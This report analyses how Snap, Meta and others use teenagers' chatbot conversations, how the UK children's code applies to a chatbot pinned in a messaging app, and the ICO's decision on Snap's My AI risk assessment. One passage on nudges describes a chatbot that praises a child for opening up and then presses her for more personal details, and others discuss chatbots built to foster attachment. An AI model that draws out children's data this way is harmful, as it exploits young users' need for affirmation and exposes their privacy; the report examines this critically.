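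Under the policy, Snap also treats chats with friends differently from chats with My AI, which appear next to them in the app. By default, Snap deletes a chat with a friend within 24 hours after the friend has read it, and it doesn't use private messages between friends to choose advertisements. Neither rule applies to chats with My AI. A teenager who has learned from years of using Snapchat that messages disappear has good reason to expect the same of the bot pinned above their friends' chats. The just-in-time notice corrects that expectation only for those who read and remember it.

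### What Meta, OpenAI and Google do with chats

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts, reels and advertisements they see on its platforms. Meta (2025) explained that someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. If a user hasn't linked WhatsApp to Meta's Accounts Center, Meta doesn't use their AI conversations on WhatsApp to personalise their other accounts.

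Where a teenager lives affects whether Meta uses their conversations with its AI chatbot to target ads. The change covered all users except those in the UK, the European Union and South Korea, with no way to opt out, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*. Meta hoped to extend it everywhere. In the United States, 36 advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, to stop the plan before it took effect (EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025)).

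Meta gave no age limit in its announcement, and its earlier promises only partly cover teenagers' chats. In *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023), Meta promised to use only age and location to show advertisements to teenagers. If that rule still holds, a 15-year-old's chats could still determine which posts and videos she sees, but not which advertisements. When Fortune (2025) asked about young people, a Meta spokesperson replied that teenagers start on the strictest setting for sensitive content and that this setting also applies to AI interactions. The setting restricts the kind of content Meta recommends but doesn't stop Meta from using the chats to recommend it.

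Meta also says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. This list is close to the legal definition of special category data, which the law protects more strictly than other personal data. Much of what worries a 14-year-old, such as a fight with a best friend, a parent's drinking or having nobody to sit with at lunch, would not obviously fall under any of these topics. Meta's promise also covers only advertisements, not recommended content.

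Companies can also use what people write to improve their models, which is called training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, trained on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Finding the rules takes effort, as OpenAI alone relied on at least six policies. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that some chatbots have separate rules for children's data, so the default for adults may not apply to a teenager's account.

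| Provider | Training on chats | Content and advertising | Retention | Specific to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap (My AI) | Uses chats to improve replies (Snap) | Uses chats to personalise both (Snap) | Until deleted or for the life of the account (ICO, as of November 2023) | May limit some uses, without details (Snap) |
| Meta (Meta AI) | By default (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*) | Uses chats for both, except in the UK, EU and South Korea at launch (The Independent) | Not established for ordinary chats. Nothing stored in the new Incognito Chat (Axios) | Only age and location used for advertisements (Meta, 2023) |
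| OpenAI and Google | By default (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*) | Exploring advertising in their chatbots (Axios) | Not established | Not established |

### Four kinds of harm

The most familiar danger is a breach, in which someone gains access to stored chats without permission. The damage depends on what the chats contain and how far back they go. A girl who starts writing to My AI at 13 and never deletes anything could have seven years of questions on file at 20. Snap acknowledged in its assessment that even a city-level location, combined with the content of someone's queries, could help identify them and expose them to physical harm. Deleting old chats automatically would reduce this risk, even for teenagers who never open a settings page.

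Companies can profile young people from their chats without any data breach, because their policies allow it. The result may be as mild as an advertisement for skin cream, or it may be worse, such as a feed that keeps returning to an insecurity a teenager mentioned once. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Axios that the more information a system has about people, the easier it becomes to ask for further private details in a way that feels natural. A critic quoted by Fortune worried that tying chats to advertising gives Meta more reason to keep people talking. If so, the business model would strengthen any tendency for confiding and attachment to reinforce each other. Nobody has shown that this has happened to teenagers, and companies hold most of the data that could show it.

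People can lose their privacy to a chatbot without ever using one. To ask for advice about a friend's eating disorder, a teenager has to describe the friend, who hasn't agreed to it and can't delete the chat. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, one participant withheld their own date of birth and phone number but admitted to being less cautious with someone else's. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, points out that Instagram's policy since December 2025 expressly covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. A teenager who never chats with Meta AI can therefore still appear in the data Meta collects if a classmate pastes in her messages.

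The gravest harm is that a child who is being abused or is thinking about suicide may tell only a chatbot, feel some relief, and never tell anyone who could step in. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* suggests that emotionally neglected adolescents may turn to AI because it is predictable and doesn't judge them, though the study didn't measure their motives. Some of these children might otherwise have told no one, and a chatbot that persuades them to call a helpline has done them some good.

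Strict confidentiality would keep a teenager's secrets from advertisers and parents, but it would also prevent any adult from learning that the teenager was in danger. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* that Meta began alerting parents in July 2026 when children have conversations about suicide or self-harm with its AI. These alerts could save a child whose parents have no idea, but they could endanger one whose parents are the reason for the conversation. A teenager who knows about the alerts may also stop confiding even in the chatbot.

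## What does the UK children's code require of a chatbot placed by default?

The UK's children's code governs how companies use children's personal data, and none of its standards covers where a feature may appear on the screen. A company can probably pin a chatbot above the friends in a 14-year-old's chat list without breaching the code. A breach is more likely if the chatbot can receive her messages before she has switched it on, because the ICO expects children to activate optional uses of their data themselves.

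### The code's legal force

Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the regulator, the ICO, to write the code. The code sets out how the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to online services that children use. *Age appropriate design* (2022), the code's full text, states that the code is not a new law.

The ICO therefore has to find a breach of data protection law, such as unfair use of a child's data, before it can fine a company that departs from the code. But section 127 of the 2018 Act requires the ICO to take the code into account when it decides whether a breach occurred, and courts must do the same where the code is relevant. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it obeyed the law. Fines for serious breaches can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

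Since September 2021, the ICO has had to apply the code to any online service "likely to be accessed by children", meaning under-18s, whether or not the company aims the service at them. "Likely" means more probable than not, so a messaging app popular with teenagers is clearly covered. Services that specifically offer children counselling are exempt, but general wellbeing apps are not. The exemption makes sense for a helpline, but the maker of a therapy chatbot for teenagers might use it to argue that the code doesn't apply to some very intimate conversations, though the UK GDPR still would. The maker of a general assistant in a messaging app couldn't make that argument, even if teenagers tell the assistant their problems.

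The ICO judges companies against the short headline of each standard. It calls the longer explanations beneath them "not prescriptive", and a company can meet a standard in its own way. Several of the passages that count most heavily against a pinned chatbot are in the explanations rather than in the headlines.

### The duty added in 2026

*Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, added a duty to Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into the design of their services. Companies whose services children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters" when deciding which safeguards are appropriate. These include "how children can best be protected and supported when using the services", as well as the fact that children may know less about the risks and their rights, and that their needs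 change as they grow up.

Slaughter and May's *Beyond the OSA DSA age assurance as a data privacy obligation*, a law firm's briefing, dates the duty to February 2026 and argues that it strengthens the code without changing much in practice. The ICO takes a similar view in its guidance *Children and the UK GDPR* (2026), which it updated on 15 May to reflect the Act. The chapter *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?* says companies that already conform to the code are "likely to comply" with the new duty.

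The main change is that the law itself now requires companies to consider children. A company that added a chatbot to its app without considering 14-year-olds would breach Article 25, whatever it thought of the ICO's code. But the duty doesn't dictate what a company decides after considering them. The words "protected and supported" are broad enough to cover where a chatbot appears. However, Article 25's safeguards exist to protect people's data, so a teenager's attachment to a chatbot probably counts only if it results from how the company uses her data.

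### A messaging app that pins a chatbot

This example is invented, but its features resemble those of My AI and Meta AI. Priya is 14 and has used a messaging app for a year. An update puts a chatbot at the top of every user's chat list, and nobody can unpin it. Tapping it opens a text box. When Priya writes a message, the company sends it to an outside AI supplier and keeps the conversation until she deletes it. The chatbot remembers facts about her, and the company uses her chats to choose posts and advertisements. Her parents can open a page that lists the topics she has discussed.

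The company knows that Priya is 14. If she had given a false birth date, standard 3 would apply. It requires a company either to establish users' ages with a certainty that matches the risk or to give all users the protections meant for children.

### Default settings and the core service

Under standard 7, settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests.

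The company would argue that a pin isn't a privacy setting. Article 25 limits how much data a company collects by default, how it uses the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Showing the same icon to every user changes none of these. The app already holds Priya's name and age because she has an account, and a chatbot she never opens receives nothing from her. The company would say that if she writes to it, she has chosen to.

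This argument works for the icon. The ICO has taken much the same view of push notifications, the messages an app sends to a phone's screen. Its *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* explains that general service notifications fall outside the code if they go to all users and personal data isn't used to target them. The ICO doesn't mention chatbots there, but a pinned icon that every user sees seems no more targeted than such a notification.

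The conversation is harder to defend. The ICO's *Default settings*, which explains standard 7, separates a company's "core or most basic service" from everything else it offers. The company needn't provide a privacy setting for data that the core service can't work without. For anything beyond the core, it should provide a setting and make high privacy the default. Optional uses of the child's data then have to be "individually selected and activated by the child".

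A messaging app needs Priya's messages and contacts to put her in touch with her friends, but it doesn't need a chatbot, and it worked without one until the update. The company could reply that an assistant is now as basic to its app as group chats. The ICO warns that it will look "very carefully" at such claims and that companies should follow the spirit of the code as well as the letter. One practical test is whether the app still serves its purpose for someone who never opens the chatbot. This one does, so the claim looks weak. It would be much stronger for ChatGPT, where the conversation is the service. On this point, the code is stricter with a chatbot that a company adds to another product than with one that a teenager seeks out.

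The company's best remaining argument is that Priya activates the chatbot herself by sending a message, and that nothing happens to her data until she does. This is a reasonable defence of the chatbot's reply, particularly if a short notice has told her where her message will go. But the ICO describes settings that stay off until the child changes them, and a chatbot whose text box is always ready isn't off in any ordinary sense.

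A single message also can't count as several separate choices. When Priya asks for help with a maths problem, she isn't asking the company to remember facts about her, keep the chat for years or use it to choose advertisements. The word "individually" suggests that she should decide on each of these.

The ICO also says that when a company adds a feature that Priya's existing settings don't cover, the new setting should be high privacy by default. She had no chance to refuse the chatbot when she chose her settings a year ago, so the company can't treat those settings as permission.

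Standard 8, on data minimisation, supports the same reading in its headline, which the company can't dismiss as mere explanation. A company may collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts of a service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged", and must give children "separate choices over which elements they wish to activate". A teenager who taps an AI suggestion in a search bar by mistake is hardly engaged knowingly. Priya's case is less clear, because she knows she is writing to a chatbot but may not know about the memory or the advertisements.

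Under these rules, the company could keep its icon at the top of the list. Tapping the icon would open a short explanation, with equally prominent buttons for turning the chatbot on and leaving it off. Memory and personalisation would stay off until Priya turned them on separately. Her data would be much safer than if the icon opened a text box ready for use, but the icon would still be there the next day if she said no.

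### Is a pin that users can't remove a forbidden nudge?

Standard 13 comes closest to covering placement. The ICO's *Nudge techniques* defines nudges as design features that lead users down the designer's preferred path. Its examples include a large green "yes" next to a "no" in small print, and a low-privacy option that takes one click when the private one takes six. A chatbot pinned to the top of a chat list fits the definition easily. The pin makes the chatbot prominent, like the green "yes", and the company has made removing the chatbot impossible rather than just slow.

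But the standard forbids nudges only when they lead children to "provide unnecessary personal data" or to weaken or turn off their privacy protections. The pin doesn't affect Priya's settings, so it breaches the standard only if it leads her to give the chatbot "unnecessary" personal data.

Whether the data Priya gives the chatbot is unnecessary depends on which service it is judged against. The app needs none of it to deliver messages to her friends, but the chatbot needs her question about fractions to help her with them. The ICO's explanation gives some support to the stricter view, which judges the data against the app's messaging, because there the ICO warns companies not to encourage children to activate options that give away "more of their personal data", without repeating the word "unnecessary". But the ICO is unlikely to have intended a reading that strict, since it would also forbid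 a prominent button inviting Priya to post a photo or start a group, and almost every social app would be in breach.

The history of the code also helps the company. The draft nudge standard that the ICO put out for consultation in 2019 would also have barred nudges that lead children to "extend their use". The wording is in Reset.Tech's *Age appropriate design code for public consultation*, apparently a copy of that draft, and in a May 2019 summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. That ban could have covered a permanent pin regardless of what data followed. The final standard leaves the phrase out. The ICO deals with features that prolong use under standard 5 instead, but the company could fairly point out that the regulator considered a broader rule on nudges and didn't adopt it.

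A pinned chatbot that users can't remove is probably a nudge, but not one the code forbids unless something else about the design pushes children to give up data or privacy.

The chatbot's messages may be a bigger problem under standard 13 than its placement. The ICO tells companies not to exploit "human affirmation needs" to get more data from children. A chatbot that praises Priya for opening up and then asks her to tell it more comes close to that. The company might reply that nobody designed the chatbot to collect secrets and it asks questions because people like a friendly assistant. That defence would be stronger if the behaviour were hard to change, but a company can instruct its chatbot not to press children for personal details.

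Small changes to the invented app would alter its position under the code. The assessments below are inferences from the ICO's text.

| Version of the app | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the pin, and the chatbot stays off until the child turns it on | Acceptable | The company uses no personal data to place the pin, and the child makes the choice |
| Everyone sees the pin, and the text box is ready for use | Doubtful | The chatbot isn't part of the core service, but it has no setting that starts off |
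| Only accounts that belong to teenagers show the pin | Pin should probably be off by default | The company uses age data to promote an extra feature |
| The chatbot sends a notification to children who have stopped writing to it | Notification must be off by default | It is not essential, and the company uses data on each child's activity to send it |
| The "turn on" button is large and "not now" is in small print | Breach | The ICO gives this kind of design as an example of a nudge |

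Pinning the chatbot for all users reaches more children, but it may be safer under the code than pinning it only for the teenagers most likely to want it, because selecting those teenagers uses their personal data. Under the ICO's *Detrimental use of children's information*, part of a toolkit for auditors that the regulator is now reviewing, any optional use of children's data to promote additional services should stay off until the child activates it. That rule would cover a greeting that mentioned a child's town or a recent search, but not a plain "Hello".

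### After the first message

Once Priya starts writing, the code has much more to do, because the company now holds what she writes.

Standard 8 limits what a company keeps as well as what it collects. The chatbot needs the last few messages to answer a follow-up question, but it doesn't need a conversation from the previous spring. The company could argue that Priya may want to scroll back. It could let her save chats for that purpose, but this is a poor reason to keep everything until she thinks to delete it.

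Under standard 12, options that use profiling must be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason to turn them on. Profiling means using data to judge or predict something about a person. Storing the fact that Priya has a brother is arguably not profiling, but inferring from her messages that she is anxious and using that to choose which posts she sees would be. In its FAQs, the ICO accepts child protection duties and the prevention of sexual abuse as compelling reasons, so the company could keep scanning chats for signs of exploitation. The ICO does not accept targeting advertisements by a child's location as a compelling reason, and targeting them by the contents of her chats seems no more compelling.

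Standard 4, on transparency, requires clear information suited to the child's age, including "bite-sized" explanations at the point where a use of data begins. For Priya, this means a notice before her first message that covers the AI supplier, the chatbot's memory and how long the company keeps her chats. In its advice on data sharing, the ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children's code* also suggests that companies prompt children, depending on their age and the risk, to speak to an adult before activating a new use of their data. The ICO evidently doesn't want companies to rely on notices alone, since the code also says they should consider protections that work even if a child ignores the privacy information. Automatically deleting chats after a month would be one such protection.

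The company doesn't have to offer parental controls. If it does, standard 11 requires it to tell Priya about them in terms she can understand and to show her an obvious sign when her parents are monitoring her. A line in the terms of service would not be enough to tell her that her parents can see the page listing her topics. The sign might make her less willing to confide in the chatbot, but she would know who could find out. A control that only lets her parents turn off the chatbot's replies would need an explanation but no monitoring sign, because it doesn't show them what she does.

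### Can the code deal with attachment?

A company must consider whether children might become fond of its chatbot when it carries out a DPIA, the risk assessment in standard 2, even though data protection law has no specific rule about this. It must complete the DPIA before launching a service that children are likely to use or significantly changing how an existing service processes data. Priya's company therefore needed one before the overnight update. The ICO's case against Snap over My AI concerned a DPIA.

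The ICO requires companies to consider whether their processing could cause emotional or developmental harm, as well as the risks of leaks and misuse. The harms it lists include social anxiety, compulsive use and loss of autonomy. Companies should also describe any nudge techniques and the commercial interests they took into account, so the assessment should cover the chatbot's pinned position even if pinning it is lawful. That position affects how many children will try the chatbot and how often they will be reminded of it, and the company can't estimate the likelihood of harm without considering both.

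If the company is large, it should in most cases ask children and parents for their views. The company would also struggle to claim that it hadn't expected children to reveal anything sensitive. GB News' *Online privacy should be treated like 'stranger danger' warnings, says UK regulator* reports an ICO survey in which about 22% of children had given AI tools personal information such as health details.

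If the company finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. But if it records the risk of attachment, takes reasonable steps and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it can launch the chatbot with the pin in place.

Standard 1, under which the child's best interests must be "a primary consideration", gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. A company may pursue its commercial interests, but the ICO thinks these are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. Priya may benefit from quick help with homework, but she would get nearly all of that benefit if the chatbot were in a menu, so the company ought to have a reason for the pin that concerns children and not only its usage figures. But the ICO asks companies to consider children's interests in how they use personal data, so a pin that uses none is a borderline case under the standard.

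Standard 5 could go further, because it bars any use of children's data that conflicts with government advice or other regulators' rules, or that evidence has "shown to be detrimental" to a child's wellbeing. The research on attachment doesn't currently meet the "shown to be detrimental" test, because the month-long trials found little or no average harm to adults and nobody has run a comparable trial with children.

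However, in *Detrimental use of data*, the ICO tells companies to take a precautionary approach where someone has "formally recommended" one while the evidence is still under debate. Its example is advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers, the government's most senior doctors, who called for more research on screen use and urged technology companies to "remove addictive capabilities" in the meantime. On that basis, the ICO considers that a company is likely to break the law if it uses children's data to power features that make it difficult to stop using a service, such as reward loops and autoplay.

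The ICO could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that answers Priya's goodbye with another question, or that writes to her when she has been away. Applying it to a chatbot that is simply warm and she grows to like would be harder to justify. The doctors' advice concerned screen-based activities and predates chatbots such as My AI by several years. Warmth also isn't obviously an "addictive capability", although Kirk and colleagues found that it made adults want their chatbot more even as they enjoyed it less. A new formal recommendation about chatbots that act like friends would make applying the reasoning to warmth much easier to justify.

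Showing that the company uses personal data would be easier, because the chatbot's replies depend on what Priya has just written, and a question about her dog may depend on what she wrote last month. Some addictive features fall outside data protection law because they work without personal data. A video feed, for example, can scroll endlessly without using data about the viewer. The pin doesn't need data about Priya either, so standard 5 doesn't cover it, however much it encourages her to return.

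The ICO doesn't appear to have used standard 5 against any chatbot for encouraging attachment. A company would contest such a case. It could point to the lack of evidence of harm on average and to the ICO's admission that it is "not an expert on matters of children's health and wellbeing". The ICO would probably answer that a precautionary rule is meant for cases where the evidence is unsettled.

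The ICO might also target memory, which is the easiest feature to challenge under data protection law because a company has to store a child's data to provide it. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory hardly affected attachment, while a warm style clearly increased it. The ICO could therefore win a case about memory without reducing attachment much.

### What the ICO has published on chatbots and children in 2026

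As of early December 2026, no ICO guidance specifically on chatbots and children had been found. The ICO updated its guidance on children's data in May but didn't revise the code itself, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms. Revisions to the code are expected later and must go before Parliament.

The more immediate prospect is a separate code of practice on AI, which the ICO (2026) listed on 29 May among its plans for the next 12 months. According to Mondaq, the code will include good practice on children's data. A week earlier, an ICO official had expressed interest in how chatbots gather and use data about individual users over time (Brandstätter, 2026, *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says*). That would include the memory and personalisation in Priya's app. The ICO's 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), covers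 advertising in chatbots, including how companies should handle profiling and user choice.

The ICO has also put pressure on the companies that make the models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have changed how they handle personal data or promised to. They agreed, for example, to explain their use of data more clearly and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The programme is for developers of large AI models, so it can miss the company that decides where a chatbot is placed. Snap decides where My AI appears and what happens to the chats, but it was not among the 11 companies the ICO chose.

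The ICO's work on the children's code has concentrated on older features. Its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025) reports that it had reviewed 32 social media and video platforms, asking mainly who could see or contact a child, whether apps shared children's locations and whether companies profiled them for advertisements. The ICO was then finishing its work on default settings and turning to mobile games. MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICO announced commitments from Snapchat on age checks and improvements to the app's location sharing, and extended the programme by six months.

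*The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, by the British children's rights group 5Rights, argues that the ICO could already use the code against harms from AI, including chatbots, if it enforced the code properly. The group has a good case on data. The ICO could tell companies, without a new law, that a chatbot in a messaging app is not part of the core service and must stay off until a child turns it on. But it would probably need a new rule to make them remove the chatbot's icon from the top of the screen.

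## What did the UK regulator decide about Snapchat's chatbot?

In May 2024 the ICO ended its investigation of My AI after deciding that Snap's written risk assessment now complied with the law. It did not decide whether Snap's use of teenagers' chats was lawful, or whether the chatbot should be listed above their friends. People often cite the case as though it settled one or both of these questions.

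### From the first assessment to the threat of a ban

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, according to the ICO's decision. Its first risk assessment, or DPIA, is dated Friday 24 February. The following Monday, Snap launched My AI for Snapchat+ subscribers. It completed a second version of the DPIA on 13 April, six days before it gave the chatbot to every UK user.

Snap asked the ICO for a meeting on 17 March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO asked informally for the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" that it "was not minded to share" at that stage. Snap offered instead to answer eight general questions that the ICO had published for companies using generative AI.

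On 19 May the ICO sent Snap an information notice, a formal demand for documents. A week later Snap supplied the fourth and latest version of the DPIA, and then the three earlier ones with parts blacked out. It argued that the hidden parts were confidential links to internal documents and didn't matter to the inquiry. The ICO insisted on full copies and received them on 5 June. On 23 June it opened a formal investigation and demanded some of the internal documents that the DPIAs referred to.

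The ICO issued its preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October, warning Snap of an order it might make and giving the company a chance to reply first. Under the proposed order, Snap would have had to stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed that it complied. In practice, this would have meant withdrawing the chatbot from the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, according to the ICO's announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said in the announcement that the findings suggested "a worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users.

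Because the notice was only preliminary, Snap didn't have to switch anything off. It sent written arguments on 3 November and a fifth DPIA on 22 November, and put its case at a hearing on 14 December. The ICO reached its decision on 21 May 2024.

### What the ICO thought was missing

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a DPIA to describe the planned use of data, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The ICO provisionally found that the first four versions of Snap's DPIA fell short on each of these requirements.

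One gap was that Snap had not considered how a generative chatbot differed from Snapchat's search function or an ordinary search engine, or how the difference might change what people typed. For example, a 14-year-old who might search for "what happens when parents divorce" could tell a chatbot what her father said last night. Snap had also failed to describe clearly the special category data it was likely to receive, even though its own log of problems with My AI's replies, from April to June 2023, showed that it was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

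The ICO also found that Snap had not assessed the risk of aiming advertisements at users aged 13 to 17, or the risk that they would be less able than adults to understand what happened to their data. Snap had noted that every risk would be "compounded" for this age group, but the two versions of its assessment written before the subscriber launch and the general release contained no measures specific to them. The ICO found this especially notable because so many Snapchat users were that age.

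Snap described some of its protections inaccurately or without explanation. For example, it claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking the content of conversations, but it didn't explain what those policies were.

The clearest example is Snap's removal of a warning not to share confidential or sensitive information with My AI. The warning appeared in My AI's just-in-time notice, and Snap counted it as a protection in the first three DPIAs. At some point in May 2023, Snap took it out of the notice and left it on a support page, where teenagers would have had to look for it. Snap recorded no reason for the change. It restored the warning on iPhones on 18 December and on Android phones on 22 December, more than two months after the regulator's preliminary notice. Anyone who first opened My AI while the warning was missing could have started confiding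 in it without seeing the warning.

### Did Snap have to consult the ICO before launch?

Article 36 requires companies to consult the ICO about any high risk that remains after safeguards. In each of the first four versions, Snap rated the extra risk to teenagers as "high", both before and after safeguards, and marked it "accepted". Snap launched the chatbot without consulting the ICO.

Snap told the ICO that the rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that meetings on 22 to 24 February 2023 had concluded that the remaining risk to children was "medium". According to Snap, someone had entered the wrong rating in the first DPIA, and nobody noticed when it was carried over into the next three. The ICO remarked on "some inconsistency" in Snap's account and found it odd that such an important error was missed four times in a process that Snap called "careful,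 thorough and rigorous". It still accepted the explanation, and so found no breach of Article 36.

The explanation is believable, since the forms were careless in other ways too, but it doesn't reflect well on the assessment. Either the rating was right and Snap released a chatbot to teenagers while recording a high risk to them, or it was wrong and nobody at Snap properly checked the line about children before either launch, or when the company prepared the fourth version for the regulator. The difference between "high" and "medium" also determined whether the ICO had a right to examine My AI before any teenager used it.

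### The seven risks in the fifth DPIA

Snap's fifth assessment was far more detailed. For each risk it rated the likelihood and severity of harm, listed its safeguards, rated what risk remained, and explained why it had rejected other measures. The ICO lists seven risks:

1. My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading replies.
2. Users may share special category data or details of criminal offences, which would make a leak more harmful.
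3. Someone may gain access to conversations without permission.
4. Users aged 13 to 17 may overshare, or rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support, answers and entertainment, which could lead to isolation or loneliness.
5. People without a Snapchat+ subscription, who can't remove My AI from the top of their chat feed, may wrongly assume that it processes their data even if they never use it.
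6. Even a rough location, combined with what someone writes, could help identify them and expose them to physical harm.
7. Users may give My AI information about other people who never chose to deal with it.

Snap then assessed the risks to teenagers separately under each of the 15 standards of the children's code. It rated the risk that they would misunderstand how My AI used their data as high before accounting for its safeguards and low afterward. Snap attributed this large reduction mainly to better explanations, but the decision does not describe any test of whether teenagers read or understood them.

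Snap also rated the remaining risk from profiling as low, because neither it nor Microsoft profiled users to deliver advertisements "within the My AI service". That reason covers only advertisements inside My AI, and Snap used keywords from chats to choose advertisements elsewhere in the app.

### Oversharing and emotional reliance

The fourth risk Snap acknowledged in writing was that a teenager might tell My AI too much and come to depend on it for comfort. The ICO's October notice had not listed emotional reliance among the missing risks. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer at Bird & Bird, counts it among the additional risks that Snap raised itself (Boardman, in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*). Snap had reason to expect such reliance, because it had described My AI as an "AI best friend" in an April 2023 document that the ICO quotes.

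The ICO describes four safeguards that Snap designed for teenagers:

- Snap tells OpenAI's model that the user is under 18, so that it answers suitably on subjects such as alcohol.
- The just-in-time notice advises teenagers to speak to an adult if they are unsure about something My AI has told them.
- Parents can see in Family Centre, Snap's set of parental tools, whether their child is using My AI. Snap later added a switch that lets them turn it off (how well this works is a separate matter).
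- My AI refuses to write essays, to discourage teenagers from using it in place of doing their homework.

None of these does much for a 15-year-old who talks to My AI every night because she has fallen out with her friends. The under-18 label may make the replies more suitable, but the chatbot could still be warm and always available. The notice gives her no reason to speak to an adult, because she isn't unsure about anything the chatbot has told her, and the essay rule is irrelevant. Only Family Centre might help, if her parents use it and realise that "is using My AI" could mean a nightly habit. The ICO didn't describe all of the fifth DPIA, so it may contain other safeguards.

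The ICO didn't examine the loneliness risk any further, and its decision gives neither Snap's rating of that risk nor the ICO's own opinion. The detailed analysis covers the three risks the ICO had raised in October: advertising to teenagers, special category data, and teenagers' understanding of how Snap uses their data. The ICO found that Snap had now assessed all three.

### A chatbot users couldn't remove, but "off by default"

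Of the seven risks, only the fifth concerns placement. In November 2023, by Snap's own account, people without a paid subscription couldn't remove My AI from the top of their chat feed. Later reports conflict on whether they still can't. But the harm Snap identified under this risk was a mistaken belief about data.

A 14-year-old with a free account might never open My AI but worry that it reads the messages she sends to her friends. A sentence in a help page could correct her, which would deal with Snap's fifth risk. Another 14-year-old with a free account might understand that My AI receives only what she writes to it, but open it one evening because it is the first thing on the screen and nobody else has replied. Within a month, she might be writing to it daily. The fifth risk doesn't cover her because she hasn't misunderstood anything. The fourth covers what may happen to her later, but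 not how the chatbot's position helped get her started.

Snap had some legal reason to treat placement this way, since the icon uses no personal data. But the law didn't require Snap to stop there. The ICO wrote in the same decision that a DPIA must consider people's rights and freedoms in general, not only their right to data protection. Snap may have covered the pin as a nudge technique when it went through the 15 standards. The ICO reports what Snap wrote about unsuitable content, transparency, homework and profiling, but not about nudges or default settings.

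Elsewhere in the fifth DPIA, Snap listed "My AI being off by default" among its safeguards. The ICO explains in brackets that this means Snap collects data only if a user interacts with the chatbot. Snap offered this as a security measure, reasoning that a breach can't expose data the company never collected.

The statement is true only in the narrow sense that My AI did nothing until someone typed. In that sense, the camera and chats with friends are off by default too. A parent would say My AI was on, because it was at the top of the chat feed, ready to answer, and most users couldn't remove it. The ICO repeated the phrase "off by default" without objecting to it, despite its own guidance on default settings. It didn't rule on whether sending a first message counts as activation, which is probably the most important question under the code for a pinned chatbot.

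### Would users be "more tentative" with a chatbot?

The ICO had asked Snap to consider whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would tell a search engine. Snap concluded that "users are likely if anything to be more tentative when using My AI".

The ICO wrote that it had not determined whether this conclusion was reasonable or valid, and treated the discussion as evidence that Snap had thought about the issue. A High Court judgment that the ICO quotes helps to explain its restraint. The court held that a company carrying out a DPIA must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and that the company fails if its starting point is demonstrably false or its approach clearly lacking. A company can therefore be wrong and still pass. But since the test requires reasonable judgment, it is strange that the ICO declined to say whether Snap's judgment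 was reasonable.

Research has not shown Snap's conclusion to be false. Experiments on whether people confide more in machines than in humans have produced mixed results, and few of them involved teenagers. But the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of Snap's assessment, in which the company thought it "probable" that it would process special category data through My AI and warned that teenagers might be inclined to overshare. Adults could be more cautious than teenagers, but then the general conclusion would not be reassuring about teenagers, the group that most concerned the regulator. Snap was also better placed than anyone to check, because it held the chats. It could have compared how often health details appeared in a sample of My AI queries and a sample of Snapchat searches, but the decision mentions no such comparison.

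### What the ICO decided and what it left open

| Question | The ICO's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the DPIA of 22 November 2023 meet Article 35? | Yes |
| Did Snap breach Article 36 by not consulting before launch? | No |
| Did the DPIAs that Snap wrote before launch meet Article 35? | Provisionally no, with no final finding |
| Did Snap have a lawful basis for using the chats? | Not assessed |
| Does Snap keep the chats for too long? | No finding |
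| Are users more cautious with My AI than with a search engine? | Neither endorsed nor rejected |
| May Snap pin My AI where users can't remove it? | Not addressed |

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts, but the ICO found only that Snap complied "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after the first launch. It called the risk assessments in the earlier versions "cursory" but made no final finding that Snap had broken the law by relying on them. Because Snap now had a compliant DPIA, an enforcement notice had nothing left to correct. As Boardman points out, fines and reprimands can address past conduct, but the ICO imposed neither.

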